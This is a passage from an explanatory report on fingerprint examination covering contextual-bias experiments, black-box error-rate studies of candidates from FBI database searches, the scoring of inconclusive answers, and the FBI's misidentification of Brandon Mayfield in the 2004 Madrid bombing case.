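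In another test, each examiner received an email asking for a second opinion on a pair of prints from a "major case" that another examiner had already identified. The two prints did come from the same finger, but the latents were borderline or worse. Only two of the 24 examiners made the identification. One wrongly excluded the pair, and the other 21 declined to reach a definite conclusion. The message didn't persuade 22 of the examiners to identify the prints, and without a group that received the prints but no message, we can't tell whether it led to the two identifications.

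### When a second print is on the screen

The main part of the same study is directly relevant to candidate lists, because an examiner who opens one may see exemplars before deciding whether the latent print is usable.

Four certified examiners first graded the latent prints for quality. Each of the 24 participants then judged at least 125 latents without an exemplar and compared at least 180 others with an exemplar, which came from the same finger half the time. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues counted a latent as "suitable" in a comparison if the examiner reached an identification or an exclusion.

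| Quality of the latent print | Judged suitable alone | With a matching exemplar | With a non-matching exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly suitable | 97.0% | 91.1% | 95.6% |
| Borderline | 32.5% | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| Highly unsuitable | 2.4% | 5.4% | 12.9% |

A non-matching exemplar made examiners far more willing to use a borderline latent. Not all of this is bias, because when the examiners saw a latent alone they were judging whether it was good enough for an identification, and an exclusion can require much less detail. If a smudged latent is recognisably a whorl and the exemplar is an arch, an examiner can rule out a match without any clear minutiae. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues accept that a print's usefulness may depend on what it is compared with, and say more research is needed to determine how many of the extra exclusions were sound.

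When examiners compared the worst latents with prints from the true source, they reached a definite conclusion 18 times, and 17 of those were false exclusions. When they compared them with prints from the wrong source, they reached one 43 times. If all 43 were exclusions, an exclusion was about two and a half times as common when the prints came from different fingers. That ratio is very low for a conclusion that removes a person from a case. The 11 examiners who lacked professional certification made 13 of the 17 false exclusions.

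An examiner with this habit might never discover it from candidate lists, where careless exclusions are nearly always correct. The habit may be weaker with real lists. The exemplars in the study came from only 16 people, while a search selects exemplars that resemble the latent, so there are fewer obvious differences.

### A lower threshold or a different picture

A story could change a conclusion in two ways. The examiner might see the same ridges as before but require less agreement, or might actually see the ridges differently. Psychologists often approach the distinction with signal detection theory. It assumes that each comparison leaves the examiner with an overall impression of agreement, and that the examiner identifies the pair when the impression exceeds a threshold, *c*. If impressions of nonmated pairs vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of mated pairs vary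 around a higher value, *d′*, then

*share of mated pairs identified = Φ(d′ − c)*

*share of nonmated pairs identified = Φ(−c),*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value of *d′* measures how well the examiner tells the two kinds of pair apart. An examiner who identifies 80% of mated pairs and 0.1% of nonmated pairs has a *d′* of 3.9 and a threshold of 3.1. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 raises the two rates to 91% and 0.5%. Correct and false identifications rise together, and *d′* stays the same.

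Stevenage and Bennett summarise an experiment in which Searston, Tangen and Eva found this pattern among students. The students answered "match" more often when the crime was serious, but they were no better or worse at telling matching from non-matching prints. This suggests that the serious crime lowered their threshold for answering "match".

If the story instead made every pair look slightly more alike, adding 0.5 to each impression, the rates would be exactly the same as if the threshold had dropped by 0.5. Researchers therefore can't tell from conclusions alone whether an examiner is lenient or sees agreement that isn't there.

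The features that examiners mark are more informative. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which examiners marked fewer minutiae in a latent print when its matching exemplar was next to it than when they studied it alone. Perhaps they searched only where the exemplar showed a feature. This does look like a change in what they noticed, although examiners also have to decide how clear a blurred fork must be before they count it as a minutia.

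If only the examiner's threshold moved, the notes are still accurate, and a stricter colleague reviewing the case could use them to reach a different conclusion. But if the examiner saw the ridges differently, the notes already contain the error.

Examiners' identification thresholds also vary widely when they are given no case details. Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025), in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, showed 56 examiners a latent print that grew over 13 steps, next to its true match. One examiner identified the smallest fragment, while six never made an identification, even with the whole latent in view. Examiners who reported more stress made somewhat more identifications (a correlation of 0.27). Because every pair was a true match, this could mean that they were more lenient or, less plausibly, more skilled. Thresholds vary so much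 that groups of 12 to 16 examiners, like those of Langenburg and colleagues, can differ noticeably just because of who is in them. The main strength of the two 2006 studies is that they avoid this problem by comparing examiners with their own past decisions.

### Why difficult prints are easier to sway

In Dror and Charlton's experiment, five of the six changed decisions involved difficult pairs. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues likewise found the largest shifts with borderline latent prints. One explanation is that a smudge can look like either a fork or a ridge ending, so examiners' expectations have more influence on how they interpret it.

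But difficult prints would show larger effects even if a story influenced every comparison equally. Suppose a story lowers the examiner's impression of agreement by 0.5 standard deviations. For a borderline pair that the examiner would otherwise identify half of the time, the identification rate falls to 31%. For a clear pair, it falls from 99.9% to 99.5%, which no experiment of this size could detect.

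Time pressure, like poor prints, can make comparisons harder. Stevenage and Bennett trained 48 students to compare fingerprints and told them the result of a DNA test in each fictitious case. The DNA result swayed the students more when they had only two seconds to look at the prints. No working examiner decides in two seconds, but the experiment shows that people can be easier to sway about the same prints when they have less time.

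A study that uses mostly clear prints may therefore find no bias in examiners who would show it on harder ones. Close non-matches matter most because they can lie near the threshold even when both prints are sharp, and a hint in favour of a match would then produce a false identification. The confession trials used exclusions from old case files, and a database search is likely to turn up closer non-matches than those.

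### How large a test would have to be

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, who found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that demonstrate confirmation bias. However, Curley and colleagues use the same review to list weaknesses in the research, including small samples, misapplied statistical tests and a failure to describe how participants were randomised. They also argue that bias need not lead to error. The stories in the 2006 experiments always contradicted the correct answer, but in real cases a person who confesses is more likely than others to have left the print.

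The best-supported finding about fingerprint examiners is that information that strongly suggests an answer can make them give up a correct identification. The Madrid experiment shows this most clearly, and the drop from 94% to 73% in the Miami-Dade study is consistent with it. The evidence that a hint makes examiners identify the wrong person is much weaker. The Miami-Dade study's 3.5% is almost the only sign of this in these experiments, although the FBI made exactly this kind of error in the Madrid case.

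The experiments were far too small to rule out an increase in false identifications. Dror and Charlton had 12 nonmated comparisons with a colleague's opinion and 12 without. Aggadi and colleagues cite a false identification rate of 0.1%. If a colleague's opinion tripled that rate, researchers would need roughly 8,000 nonmated comparisons of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

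## How often are examiners wrong about prints selected by a search?

To measure how often examiners identify the wrong person, researchers need thousands of comparisons between prints from different fingers, far more than the bias experiments included. They get these comparisons from black-box studies, in which examiners compare pairs of prints whose true sources the researchers know. The researchers count the wrong conclusions but don't examine how the examiners reached them.

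The results depend heavily on how researchers choose the pairs of prints that come from different people. Examiners can usually exclude a random stranger's print easily, but a search can return a stranger's print that is similar enough to be harder to exclude.

### Why a larger database contains better look-alikes

The number of convincing wrong candidates that a search could find is, on average,

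*number of fingers in the database × chance that a random finger resembles the latent print this closely.*

Suppose one finger in a billion would resemble the burglar's print closely enough to tempt an examiner to call it a match. That figure is invented, but the sizes of the two FBI databases in the table come from draft instructions for the *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*.

| Prints compared or searched | Fingers | Expected look-alikes | Chance of at least one |
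|---|---|---|---|
| Three suspects named by a detective | 30 | 0.00000003 | 1 in 33 million |
| A local database of 1 million people | 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| The FBI's database in 2009 (58 million people) | 580 million | 0.58 | 44% |
| The FBI's database in 2021 (128 million people) | 1.28 billion | 1.28 | 72% |

A resemblance that would be astonishing in one of three suspects is more likely than not in a search of the FBI's current database.

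The growth of the FBI's database since 2009 matters less than the table may suggest. If each additional agreeing minutia makes a coincidence ten times rarer, the best look-alike in a database 2.2 times as large would agree on only about a third of a minutia more. Better software may matter more, because a look-alike can mislead an examiner only if the search finds it. The FBI's current system, Next Generation Identification (NGI), is much better than its predecessor at searching with poor latent prints. It also stores several impressions of each finger instead of one, and each extra impression is another chance for pressure or distortion to produce a resemblance.

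The chance of a coincidence also varies greatly between latent prints, because ridges don't end at random. Near a delta, where ridges from three directions meet, many may end side by side and point the same way. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022) report in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* that a group of experts listed such places as likely sources of close non-matches, along with arches and loops with few ridges. A latent with eight minutiae from a common arrangement could have many look-alikes in a database where a clearer print has none.

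*The relation between sensitivity, similar non-matches and database size* (2014) notes that a larger database raises both the chance of finding the culprit and the number of close non-matches.

### What the main tests found

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), a collaboration between the FBI and Noblis, was the first large test. Its nonmated pairs were difficult comparisons from searches of the FBI's earlier system. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with candidates from that system's successor, NGI. Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu (2021) studied two close non-matches in a mandatory proficiency test, and Duke Law's *fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020) reproduces their abstract.

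| Test | Participants and design | False identifications | False exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues | 169 examiners, about 100 pairs each | 6 of 4,083 nonmated comparisons (0.1%) | 7.5% of mated comparisons |
| Miami-Dade, by Pacheco and colleagues | 109 examiners from 76 agencies, pairs of varying difficulty | 3.0% of nonmated comparisons | 7.5% of mated comparisons |
| Houston, summarised by CSAFE | One laboratory, 376 prints in 144 blind test cases | None | Not comparable, as the unit is a print |
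| Koehler and Liu | 125 Chinese agencies, two close non-matches | 17 of 107 (15.9%) and 27 of 96 (28.1%) | Not applicable |
| Hicklin and colleagues | 156 examiners, about 100 pairs each | 23 of 11,394 nonmated responses (0.2%) | 4.2% of mated responses |

Examiners exclude the right person far more often than they identify the wrong one. In the 2011 study, 85% of the examiners made at least one false exclusion, although 65% of participants said they were unaware of having made one since their training. Palm prints show the same imbalance. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a study of 226 examiners that found a false identification rate of 0.7% and a false exclusion rate of 9.5%.

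The Miami-Dade rate of false identifications looks high compared with the rates in the two FBI studies, but Pacheco and colleagues thought that 35 of the 42 errors might be clerical, such as an examiner recording the wrong choice. Counting only the other seven would give a rate of about 0.5%. The 35 still matter, since a clerical error in casework can also put the wrong name in a report. But a second examiner would probably find a clerical error more quickly than one caused by a print that looks like a match.

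The Houston examiners made no false identifications, which is more reassuring than the same result in an open test because they didn't know which cases were tests. But the sample was only 376 prints, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8% per print. According to CSAFE, examiners were more than twice as likely to reach a correct conclusion on prints that software graded "Good" as on those it graded "Ugly".

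### The 2025 test of candidates from the FBI's current system

Hicklin and colleagues wanted to know whether NGI's larger database and better software had made examiners' work riskier. They used 150 latent prints from 23 people, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026). Apart from one file-naming error, they paired each latent once with its true source and once with a wrong candidate, as planned.

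Each examiner received 20 mated and 80 nonmated pairs without knowing the proportion. The examiners worked through them one at a time in a fixed order and couldn't skip any. They gave 14,224 responses in all.

| Response | 2,830 responses on mated pairs | 11,394 responses on nonmated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (false) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (false) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
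| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

One participant made 13 of the 23 false identifications, according to *Noblis-FBI Black Box 2 Fingerprint Study* (2025), a podcast episode about the results. If that person judged all 80 of their nonmated pairs, they wrongly identified about 16% of them. The other 155 examiners had a combined rate of about 0.09%, and at least 145 of them made no false identifications.

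The average error rate of 0.2% therefore describes almost nobody in the study. Most participants had a lower rate, and one had a rate about 80 times as high. It is hard to tell from a single case how common such examiners are in the profession. Finding one among 156 participants is compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about 3.5%, and the average would change a lot if the next study happened to recruit three of them or none.

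Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had increased since the 2011 study. The published 2011 rates leave out many poor latents, so a fair comparison uses all responses in both studies. On nonmated pairs, false identifications went from 0.11% of responses in 2011 to 0.20% in 2025. On mated pairs, false exclusions went from 5.3% to 4.2%.

The first figure has nearly doubled, but it is based on 6 errors in the earlier study and 23 in the later one. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about one time in eight, even before accounting for one person having made most of the later errors. Without that person, the later rate is slightly lower than the 2011 rate. The data are therefore consistent with no change, but also with a substantial increase.

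Hicklin and colleagues suggest that laboratories' precautions for NGI searches may be working. That's possible, but the two studies also used different prints. Examiners identified about 32% of the mated pairs in 2011 and 63% in 2025, probably in large part because the 2011 study deliberately included many poor-quality latents. With clearer prints, examiners might make few false identifications even if the wrong candidates had become more similar to the latents.

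### Why examiners repeat some errors and not others

No two examiners in the 2025 study made the same false identification, although about 75 examiners judged each of the 151 nonmated pairs. If a pair had been deceptive enough to mislead one examiner in six, about a dozen examiners would have made a false identification on it.

The false identifications therefore look more like individual lapses than the result of a few pairs similar enough to mislead many examiners. If the 23 errors had fallen on pairs at random, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that no two examiners made an error on the same pair. The 2011 errors also look like individual lapses. Five of the six were on pairs that a large majority of other examiners correctly excluded, and the examiners who made the errors rated only two of the six comparisons as difficult.

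In the 2025 study, other examiners repeated 15% of the false exclusions. If all mated pairs had been equally easy to exclude by mistake, we would expect only about 4%. Ulery and colleagues had earlier estimated that two independent examiners would both wrongly exclude a mated pair 0.85% of the time, three times what examiners' overall error rate implied. By those figures, a second examiner would repeat a false exclusion about 16% of the time.

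The likely reason is that some prints from the same finger look different. In one 2011 pair, the finger had apparently twisted as it left the latent print, which changed how the ridges seemed to flow, and 13 of 29 examiners excluded it. In another, the exemplar was badly distorted, and 15 of 18 examiners excluded it. No examiner identified either pair. A second opinion protects well against a lapse but less well against a misleading image, because both examiners see the same image.

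In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 participants from the first study about seven months later and found that examiners also changed about one in ten of their own identifications and exclusions. Most of the changed answers became inconclusive, so these examiners had usually changed their minds about whether the prints agreed enough, and seldom switched between identification and exclusion.

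### Two pairs that fooled many examiners

The error rates in Koehler and Liu's study are roughly 80 and 140 times the 2025 average. Chance can't explain the gap, since even the lower ends of the confidence intervals are 9.5% and 19.4%. The gap also doesn't depend much on how the study treated agencies that gave no usable answer. Of all 125 agencies, including any that didn't answer or were inconclusive, 13.6% made the first error and 21.6% made the second.

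Both results can be true because the studies tested different kinds of candidates. Hicklin and colleagues measured how often examiners err across 151 wrong candidates from searches. Koehler and Liu measured how often agencies err on two wrong candidates that are known to be, or turned out to be, exceptionally deceptive.

The history of the first pair supports this explanation. Eldridge and colleagues report that it came from an earlier study funded by the US National Institute of Justice, in which 11 of 124 examiners (9%) wrongly identified it. In a second study, 3 of 29 experienced examiners (10%) made the same error, and Koehler and Liu then used the pair in theirs. Three groups made this error at rates far above the usual average, so most of the difference must come from the prints. The somewhat higher rate among the Chinese agencies may be partly chance, or may reflect their training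 or a lower threshold for identification.

Close non-matches also vary in difficulty. In 2012 Langenburg and colleagues tested 158 experts with five cases from a search of about 600 million fingerprint images and found a false identification rate of 2.2%. This rate is ten times the 2025 average but far below Koehler and Liu's rates.

Nobody knows how often a search returns a pair as deceptive as Koehler and Liu's. Hicklin and colleagues had none among their 151 pairs, but even if those were a random sample of what searches return, such deceptive pairs could still make up as much as 2% of wrong candidates. If the share were 1% and examiners wrongly identified a fifth of them, these pairs alone would produce false identifications in 0.2% of comparisons with wrong candidates, the same rate as all the errors in the 2025 study combined. About 18% of lists with 20 wrong candidates would contain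 at least one such pair.

If 28% of agencies wrongly identify a pair, a second agency that judges it independently will make the same false identification about 28% of the time. The finding that no examiner repeated another's false identification therefore applies to the kinds of pairs in the FBI studies, not to the hardest close non-matches.

Eldridge and colleagues tried to find out which latents are likely to produce wrong candidates that look close. They collected prints from about 100 donors, searched them in several countries' databases and selected 18 wrong candidates that looked particularly close. Half of the latents came from areas of skin that the team's experts had picked as dangerous, and half were prints that donors had left while handling objects. The researchers cropped the latents to remove obvious differences and did not let examiners answer "inconclusive". Between 40 and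 47 examiners judged each pair.

The examiners made very few false identifications, and slightly more on the incidental prints than on the supposedly dangerous ones. They also disagreed about which pairs were close non-matches. These results give little support to the experts' list of danger signs, but the examiners knew the experiment was about close non-matches, and that warning may have kept them from error. If so, similar warnings in training could help prevent errors. The pairs also may not have been hard enough, since the researchers drew most of them at random from a pool instead of searching it for the closest ones.

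### How to count an inconclusive answer

In the 2025 study, examiners gave an inconclusive answer for about one in six or seven pairs. The error rate depends heavily on whether researchers count these answers as correct, count them as errors or exclude them. The table shows the 2025 error rates under each rule, leaving out latents that examiners judged to be of no value.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate on nonmated pairs | Error rate on mated pairs |
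|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 0.24% | 5.0% |
| Leave them out | 0.29% | 6.3% |
| Count them as errors | 16% | 26% |

Researchers usually count inconclusive answers as correct, according to *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025). The argument for this is that an examiner who calls a smudge inconclusive has said nothing false and may have given the only responsible answer. But under this rule, an examiner could get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time. An examiner who expects to be scored could lower their error rate by answering "inconclusive" on every hard pair, even though those are the pairs detectives would bring to the laboratory.

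Arkes and Koehler would leave inconclusives out of the error rate. This suits a juror who has heard that an examiner identified the defendant and wants to know how accurate definite conclusions are. Dror and Scurich are among those who treat inconclusives as potential errors. If nearly every examiner can see that two prints match, one who can't decide has failed at the task. But counting every inconclusive as an error would unfairly blame examiners for latents that nobody could use.

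Luby and Kadane propose to divide the blame by looking at who gives inconclusive answers, and to which pairs. They imagine a test in which a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two of the eight participants answered "inconclusive" to everything and the others never did, the participants are the cause. If everyone was inconclusive on one of the four pairs and on no other, the cause is that pair. In real data, Luby and Kadane calculate

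*examiners' share = variance between examiners ÷ (variance between examiners + variance between pairs),*

where the variances measure how much the rate of inconclusive answers differs from one examiner to the next and from one pair to the next. For the 2011 study, in which they include "no value" answers, the examiners' share was 6.5% on mated pairs and 15.5% on nonmated pairs. If we treat those shares of the inconclusive answers as errors, the error rates rise from 7.5% to about 11% on mated pairs and from 0.1% to about 3% on nonmated pairs.

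The method is a clear improvement on treating every inconclusive answer alike, but the examiners' share of the variance depends partly on which prints researchers choose. If they mix very clear prints with very poor ones, the variance between pairs goes up and the examiners' share goes down, even though the examiners haven't changed. Ulery and colleagues chose prints with a wide range of quality. Examiners can also differ widely when their share is low. Some failed to reach a conclusion on 25% of their pairs and others on 85%.

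The dispute matters less to the risk of accusing the wrong person than the table suggests. An inconclusive answer on a nonmated pair accuses nobody, so combining such answers with false identifications gives a rate that measures neither well. Choosing between the first two rules changes the 2025 rate only from 0.24% to 0.29%. Inconclusive answers do, however, account for most missed culprits. Examiners failed to identify the true source in 37% of responses to mated pairs, and only about a ninth of those failures were false exclusions.

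### Volunteers who know it's a test

Most participants in the 2011 study were volunteers, although some employers encouraged or required their staff to take part. Participants had a median of 10 years' experience, and 83% had professional certification. Ulery and colleagues thought a representative sample was not feasible because there is no list of all latent print examiners in the United States. Less confident examiners may be less likely to volunteer, which would make the measured error rates too low.

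Participants also know that researchers will check their answers. They may take more care, or may choose "inconclusive" where they would have given a definite answer in a real case. Undark (2026) reports that firearms examiners at the Houston laboratory sometimes spotted the test cases hidden in their casework, and that their results changed when they did.

Other features of the tests could make the error rates too high. The answers are anonymous and have no consequences for anyone, so a busy examiner might hurry. Participants in the FBI studies had to use the researchers' software, with limited tools for adjusting the images, and couldn't ask for a better exemplar or consult a colleague. These tests also left out verification by a second examiner.

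*On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) argues that the tests use better latents than crime scenes provide, and mix mated and nonmated pairs in proportions that may not resemble casework. One of the paper's peer reviewers replied that critics always call the tests too easy or too hard compared with casework, but never define casework. The reviewer has a point, because laboratories differ in the crimes they handle and the latents they accept, so no single test can give an error rate for all of them. Researchers could at least report separate rates for easy and hard comparisons, so that a laboratory could apply the ones that suit its own work.

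The examiners in the 2025 study faced the look-alikes that a search produces, but they saw each wrong candidate on its own, without a rank or a score. The results therefore leave out any effect of a candidate's position in the list.

### From one comparison to a whole list

An error rate of 0.2% sounds tiny, but an examiner who works through a candidate list makes many comparisons. If the burglar isn't in the database, all 20 candidates are wrong, and each is another opportunity for a false identification. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

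*1 − (1 − error rate per comparison)^(number of wrong candidates).*

If an examiner has a 0.2% chance of wrongly identifying each candidate and compares 20 wrong candidates, the chance of at least one false identification is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%, assuming the errors are independent. With ten wrong candidates, the chance is about 2%.

The proportion of identifications that are false changes even more. In the 2025 study, examiners made about 1,770 correct identifications and 23 false ones, so about 1 in 80 was wrong. A laboratory might run 100 searches and compare 20 candidates from each, with the true source on 40 of the lists. At the study's rates, its examiners would make about 25 correct identifications and 4 false ones, so about 1 in 7 would be wrong. The proportion is higher because they would compare 49 wrong candidates for every right one, whereas examiners in the study compared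 four.

These numbers illustrate how small risks add up, but they aren't estimates of what happens in a laboratory, partly because errors on the same list probably aren't independent. All 20 comparisons involve the same latent print and usually the same examiner. A misleading flaw in the latent may make several candidates seem to match, while a clear latent may carry almost no risk with any of them. Two of the six false identifications in 2011 involved a single latent, which examiners matched to exemplars from two different people. When errors cluster like this, they affect fewer lists. With an average error rate of 0.2% per comparison, dependence can't raise the chance of an error on a list of 20 above 4%, but it can make that chance much lower.

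The participant with 13 errors shows how much it can matter if errors are concentrated among a few examiners. An examiner who wrongly identifies 16% of nonmated pairs would make at least one false identification on about 97% of such lists. The other 155 examiners, whose combined rate is 0.09%, would do so on just under 2%. If all 156 handled the same number of lists, about 2.4% of the lists would have an error, rather than 4%. A laboratory that employed someone like the outlier would have an urgent problem that the average hides.

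The rate per comparison may also be wrong for a real list. Candidates near the bottom usually resemble the latent less than those at the top, which should make them easier to exclude. But an examiner may be too ready to accept the first candidate as a match, and a single pair like Koehler and Liu's would be far more likely to mislead the examiner than the other 19 candidates together.

The blind tests in Houston are a rough check on the 4% error rate per list, because the test prints went through the laboratory's ordinary work, including its searches. If only half of the 376 prints had led to a full list of wrong candidates, that rate would have produced seven or eight false identifications, but the laboratory made none. Its verifiers may have caught some errors, and its examiners may have compared fewer than 20 candidates per search, but the result suggests that 4% is too high for that laboratory's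 reported conclusions.

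## How did experienced examiners misidentify Brandon Mayfield?

Error rates measure how often examiners identify the wrong person, but they don't explain how a skilled examiner makes this mistake or why colleagues then agree. Real errors are hard to analyze because investigators often have only the wrong person's prints. The Brandon Mayfield case, which Dror and colleagues used as a cover story in their 2006 experiment, is an exception. Investigators eventually had the prints of the man who left the latent print, so they could check each feature the examiners had relied on.

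The fullest account is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), which draws on more than 70 interviews and the advice of three outside fingerprint experts. Its chapter *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* reconstructs what happened, and *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* compares the latent print with both men's fingerprints.

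### From seven features to a suspect

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Near one of the stations, Spanish police found a stolen van containing a blue plastic bag of detonators. The bag had two usable fingerprints, numbered 17 and 20, and the police sent images of them to the FBI through Interpol.

Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's latent print unit, encoded seven minutiae in print 17. He searched three databases, which covered people arrested for crimes, people fingerprinted for reasons such as government employment, and suspected terrorists. He found no match among the candidates from the second and third. On the list from the criminal database, he identified the print as the left index finger of the candidate ranked fourth of 20. He then stopped comparing the print with the other candidates, as was normal in the unit.

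The list gave no names. When Green looked up the candidate's FBI number, he found that the candidate print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, whom police had arrested as a teenager in 1985 on a car burglary charge that did not lead to a conviction.

The software ranked Mayfield fourth, and Green rejected the three candidates above him, so the case is a poor example of the bias toward top-ranked candidates that Dror and Wertheim found. Mayfield's print was a close non-match, a similar print from a different person, which searches of large databases tend to find. The FBI later had to get the true source's prints from Spain, so presumably its database didn't include them and every candidate on the list was wrong.

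Green also had many opportunities to make a mistake. He searched at least seven other latents from the investigation without identifying anyone, and each search returned 10 to 20 candidates per database. If he ran all eight latents through all three databases, he had 240 to 480 candidates to compare. Suppose his chance of a false identification was 0.1% per comparison, half the average in the 2025 test by Hicklin and colleagues. If errors are independent, he would have had a 21% to 38% chance of making at least one false identification.

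### How the latent came to look like Mayfield's print

A week after the bombing images arrived, Green prepared a chart of 15 minutiae that he said the latent shared with Mayfield's finger. When other FBI examiners later identified the true source, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, they relied on ten of the same places in the latent. For example, in the latent, Mayfield's print and Daoud's print, an examiner who counted three ridges up from a distinctive mark near the bottom and looked to the right would find a ridge ending.

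The Inspector General called this degree of similarity extremely unusual. But the similarity was weaker than that suggests, because the ten minutiae agreed mainly in position and direction. Green had correctly judged the type of only three of them, meaning whether the ridge ended, forked or did something else.

Green's encoding shows how some of the mistakes arose. He marked seven minutiae for the search before he could have seen Mayfield's print, and afterwards he reinterpreted five of them. The table compares both readings with Daoud's finger.

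| Number on Green's chart | Encoded for the search | After seeing Mayfield's print | In Daoud's finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fork | Ending | Fork |
| 12 | Fork | Ending | Fork |
| 13 | Ending | Fork | Ending |
| 11 | Ending | Ending, one ridge lower | Ending or fork in the original place, nothing one ridge lower |
| 5 | Fork | Ending | Ending |
| 2 | Ending | Ending | Fork |
| 3 | Ending | Ending | Fork |

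Green got four of the seven right before he saw Mayfield's print and only one right afterwards. Some revision is reasonable, but all five changes made his reading of the latent more like Mayfield's print, and four of them made it less like the true source's print.

The Inspector General called this circular reasoning, because the examiner uses the exemplar to decide what the latent shows and then counts the resulting agreement as evidence of a match. Green said he routinely ignored his encoding when he began a comparison, so he never had to explain why his first reading had been wrong. Investigators could reconstruct how his reading changed only because he had marked the minutiae by hand for the search.

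Five of the 15 minutiae on the chart don't exist in Daoud's finger. One is number 11, which Green had moved down a ridge. It and one other lie at the edge of the latent, where a ridge may seem to end only because the impression stops. A third is a gap in a ridge whose neighbours run straight on, which usually means a flaw in the impression. The last two are so unclear that the Inspector General thought nobody would have marked them with confidence without seeing Mayfield's print.

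Examiners don't encode every feature they see, so the record can't prove that Green first noticed the other four features only after looking at the exemplar. The Inspector General's consultants found little or no support for those features in the latent print itself, which is better evidence that he did.

The extra minutiae raised Green's total from ten to 15, so he didn't need a supervisor's written approval, which FBI rules required for any identification based on fewer than 12. The Inspector General doubted that seeking approval would have prevented the error, because the supervisor would probably have been Michael Wieners, a unit chief who had already told Green that the match looked good.

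### Fine details and explained differences

Green and Wieners also relied on the finest details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. None of the details they cited corresponds to anything in Daoud's prints. Wieners found a pair of tiny dots between two ridges "very persuasive". The dots appear in a rolled print the Army took from Mayfield, but not in a flat print of the same finger taken the same day or in the prints from his arrest.

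Green didn't look for fine details, such as specks and irregular ridge edges, until he had begun the comparison. A poor latent print has many of these, and some will resemble something in almost any print it is compared with. Green and Wieners counted the details that agreed with Mayfield's print and treated the rest as distortion.

The examiners also had to explain away larger differences in the upper left of the latent, where clear minutiae matched nothing in Mayfield's finger. Under the FBI's rule, a single unexplained difference should have prevented an identification. Green decided that this part came from a separate touch, either by another person or by a part of Mayfield's finger missing from his exemplars. But the ridges flowed consistently across the gap, and the latent showed none of the usual signs of two touches, such as misaligned ridges or a change in pressure.

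The distances between minutiae also differed, with one pair 1.52 millimetres apart in the latent and 1.09 in Mayfield's print. Green thought this was because the finger had slipped or twisted. But the consultants said slippage couldn't adequately explain why some distances were longer in the latent and others shorter along roughly the same axis.

An identification that depends on several explanations can be unlikely even if each explanation is plausible. If there are five independent explanations, each 70% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 17%. The Inspector General reached a similar conclusion without calculating probabilities, and thought "inconclusive" would have been a better answer.

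### Colleagues agree and Spain objects

Wieners asked John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, to verify the identification. Massey knew that Green had already made it. He waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints before agreeing on March 19, which suggests some care. He left no record of his reasoning and later declined to be interviewed. Wieners also reviewed the match, although the upper-left area had worried him from the start. He told the Inspector General that he hadn't made a complete examination and that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased him.

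At least two other FBI examiners looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult for the time he had. Green showed the prints to the other because he was proud of the identification. That examiner was concerned about several differences and may have said so in passing, but he also didn't have time to study the prints. When the FBI later applied for a warrant, its affidavit described a "100% identification" that Massey and Wieners had verified. Its account of the identification didn't mention the two examiners who had reached no conclusion.

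On April 13, the Spanish police reported that their comparison was "negativo". Green and Wieners looked at the prints again, and two days later the laboratory said it was absolutely confident in its identification. It had not found out why the Spanish examiners disagreed or given the prints to an examiner who had no earlier conclusion to defend.

Wieners flew to Madrid on April 21 to explain the identification. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity but objected to the upper-left area and to the shape of the ridges below the finger joint. Wieners had an explanation for each difference. He and an FBI colleague left expecting the Spanish to accept the identification, but Spanish officials said afterwards that they had agreed only to look again.

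In a letter appended to the Inspector General's review, Karin Immergut, the US attorney in Oregon, wrote that the Spanish examiner who eventually identified Daoud had thought "for sure" after the meeting that the print was Mayfield's. This complicates the Spanish account, though Immergut was defending her office's description of the meeting to a judge and so had a reason to stress the remark. If her account is accurate, a confident presentation briefly persuaded an examiner whose laboratory had raised the right objections.

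### The arrest and the true source

By then the FBI had been watching Mayfield for a month. It had learned that he was a lawyer and a Muslim, and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. It had found no record of him travelling abroad, and the affidavit suggested that he might have travelled under a false name.

According to the Inspector General, officials had drafted the passage about "the likelihood of false travel documents" before they searched Mayfield's home. The only supporting evidence they could identify was the fingerprint match. The investigators were also reasoning in a circle, because they used the match to explain the lack of travel records when that lack should have made them doubt the match.

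After journalists began asking about an American suspect, the FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6 as a material witness, a person whom a court can detain to secure their testimony. The judge later ordered the government to give the latent print to an expert of the defence's choice. Mayfield's lawyers chose Kenneth Moses, a former San Francisco police examiner, from three names the FBI laboratory had recommended. On May 19, Moses testified that 16 minutiae corresponded and that the print was Mayfield's.

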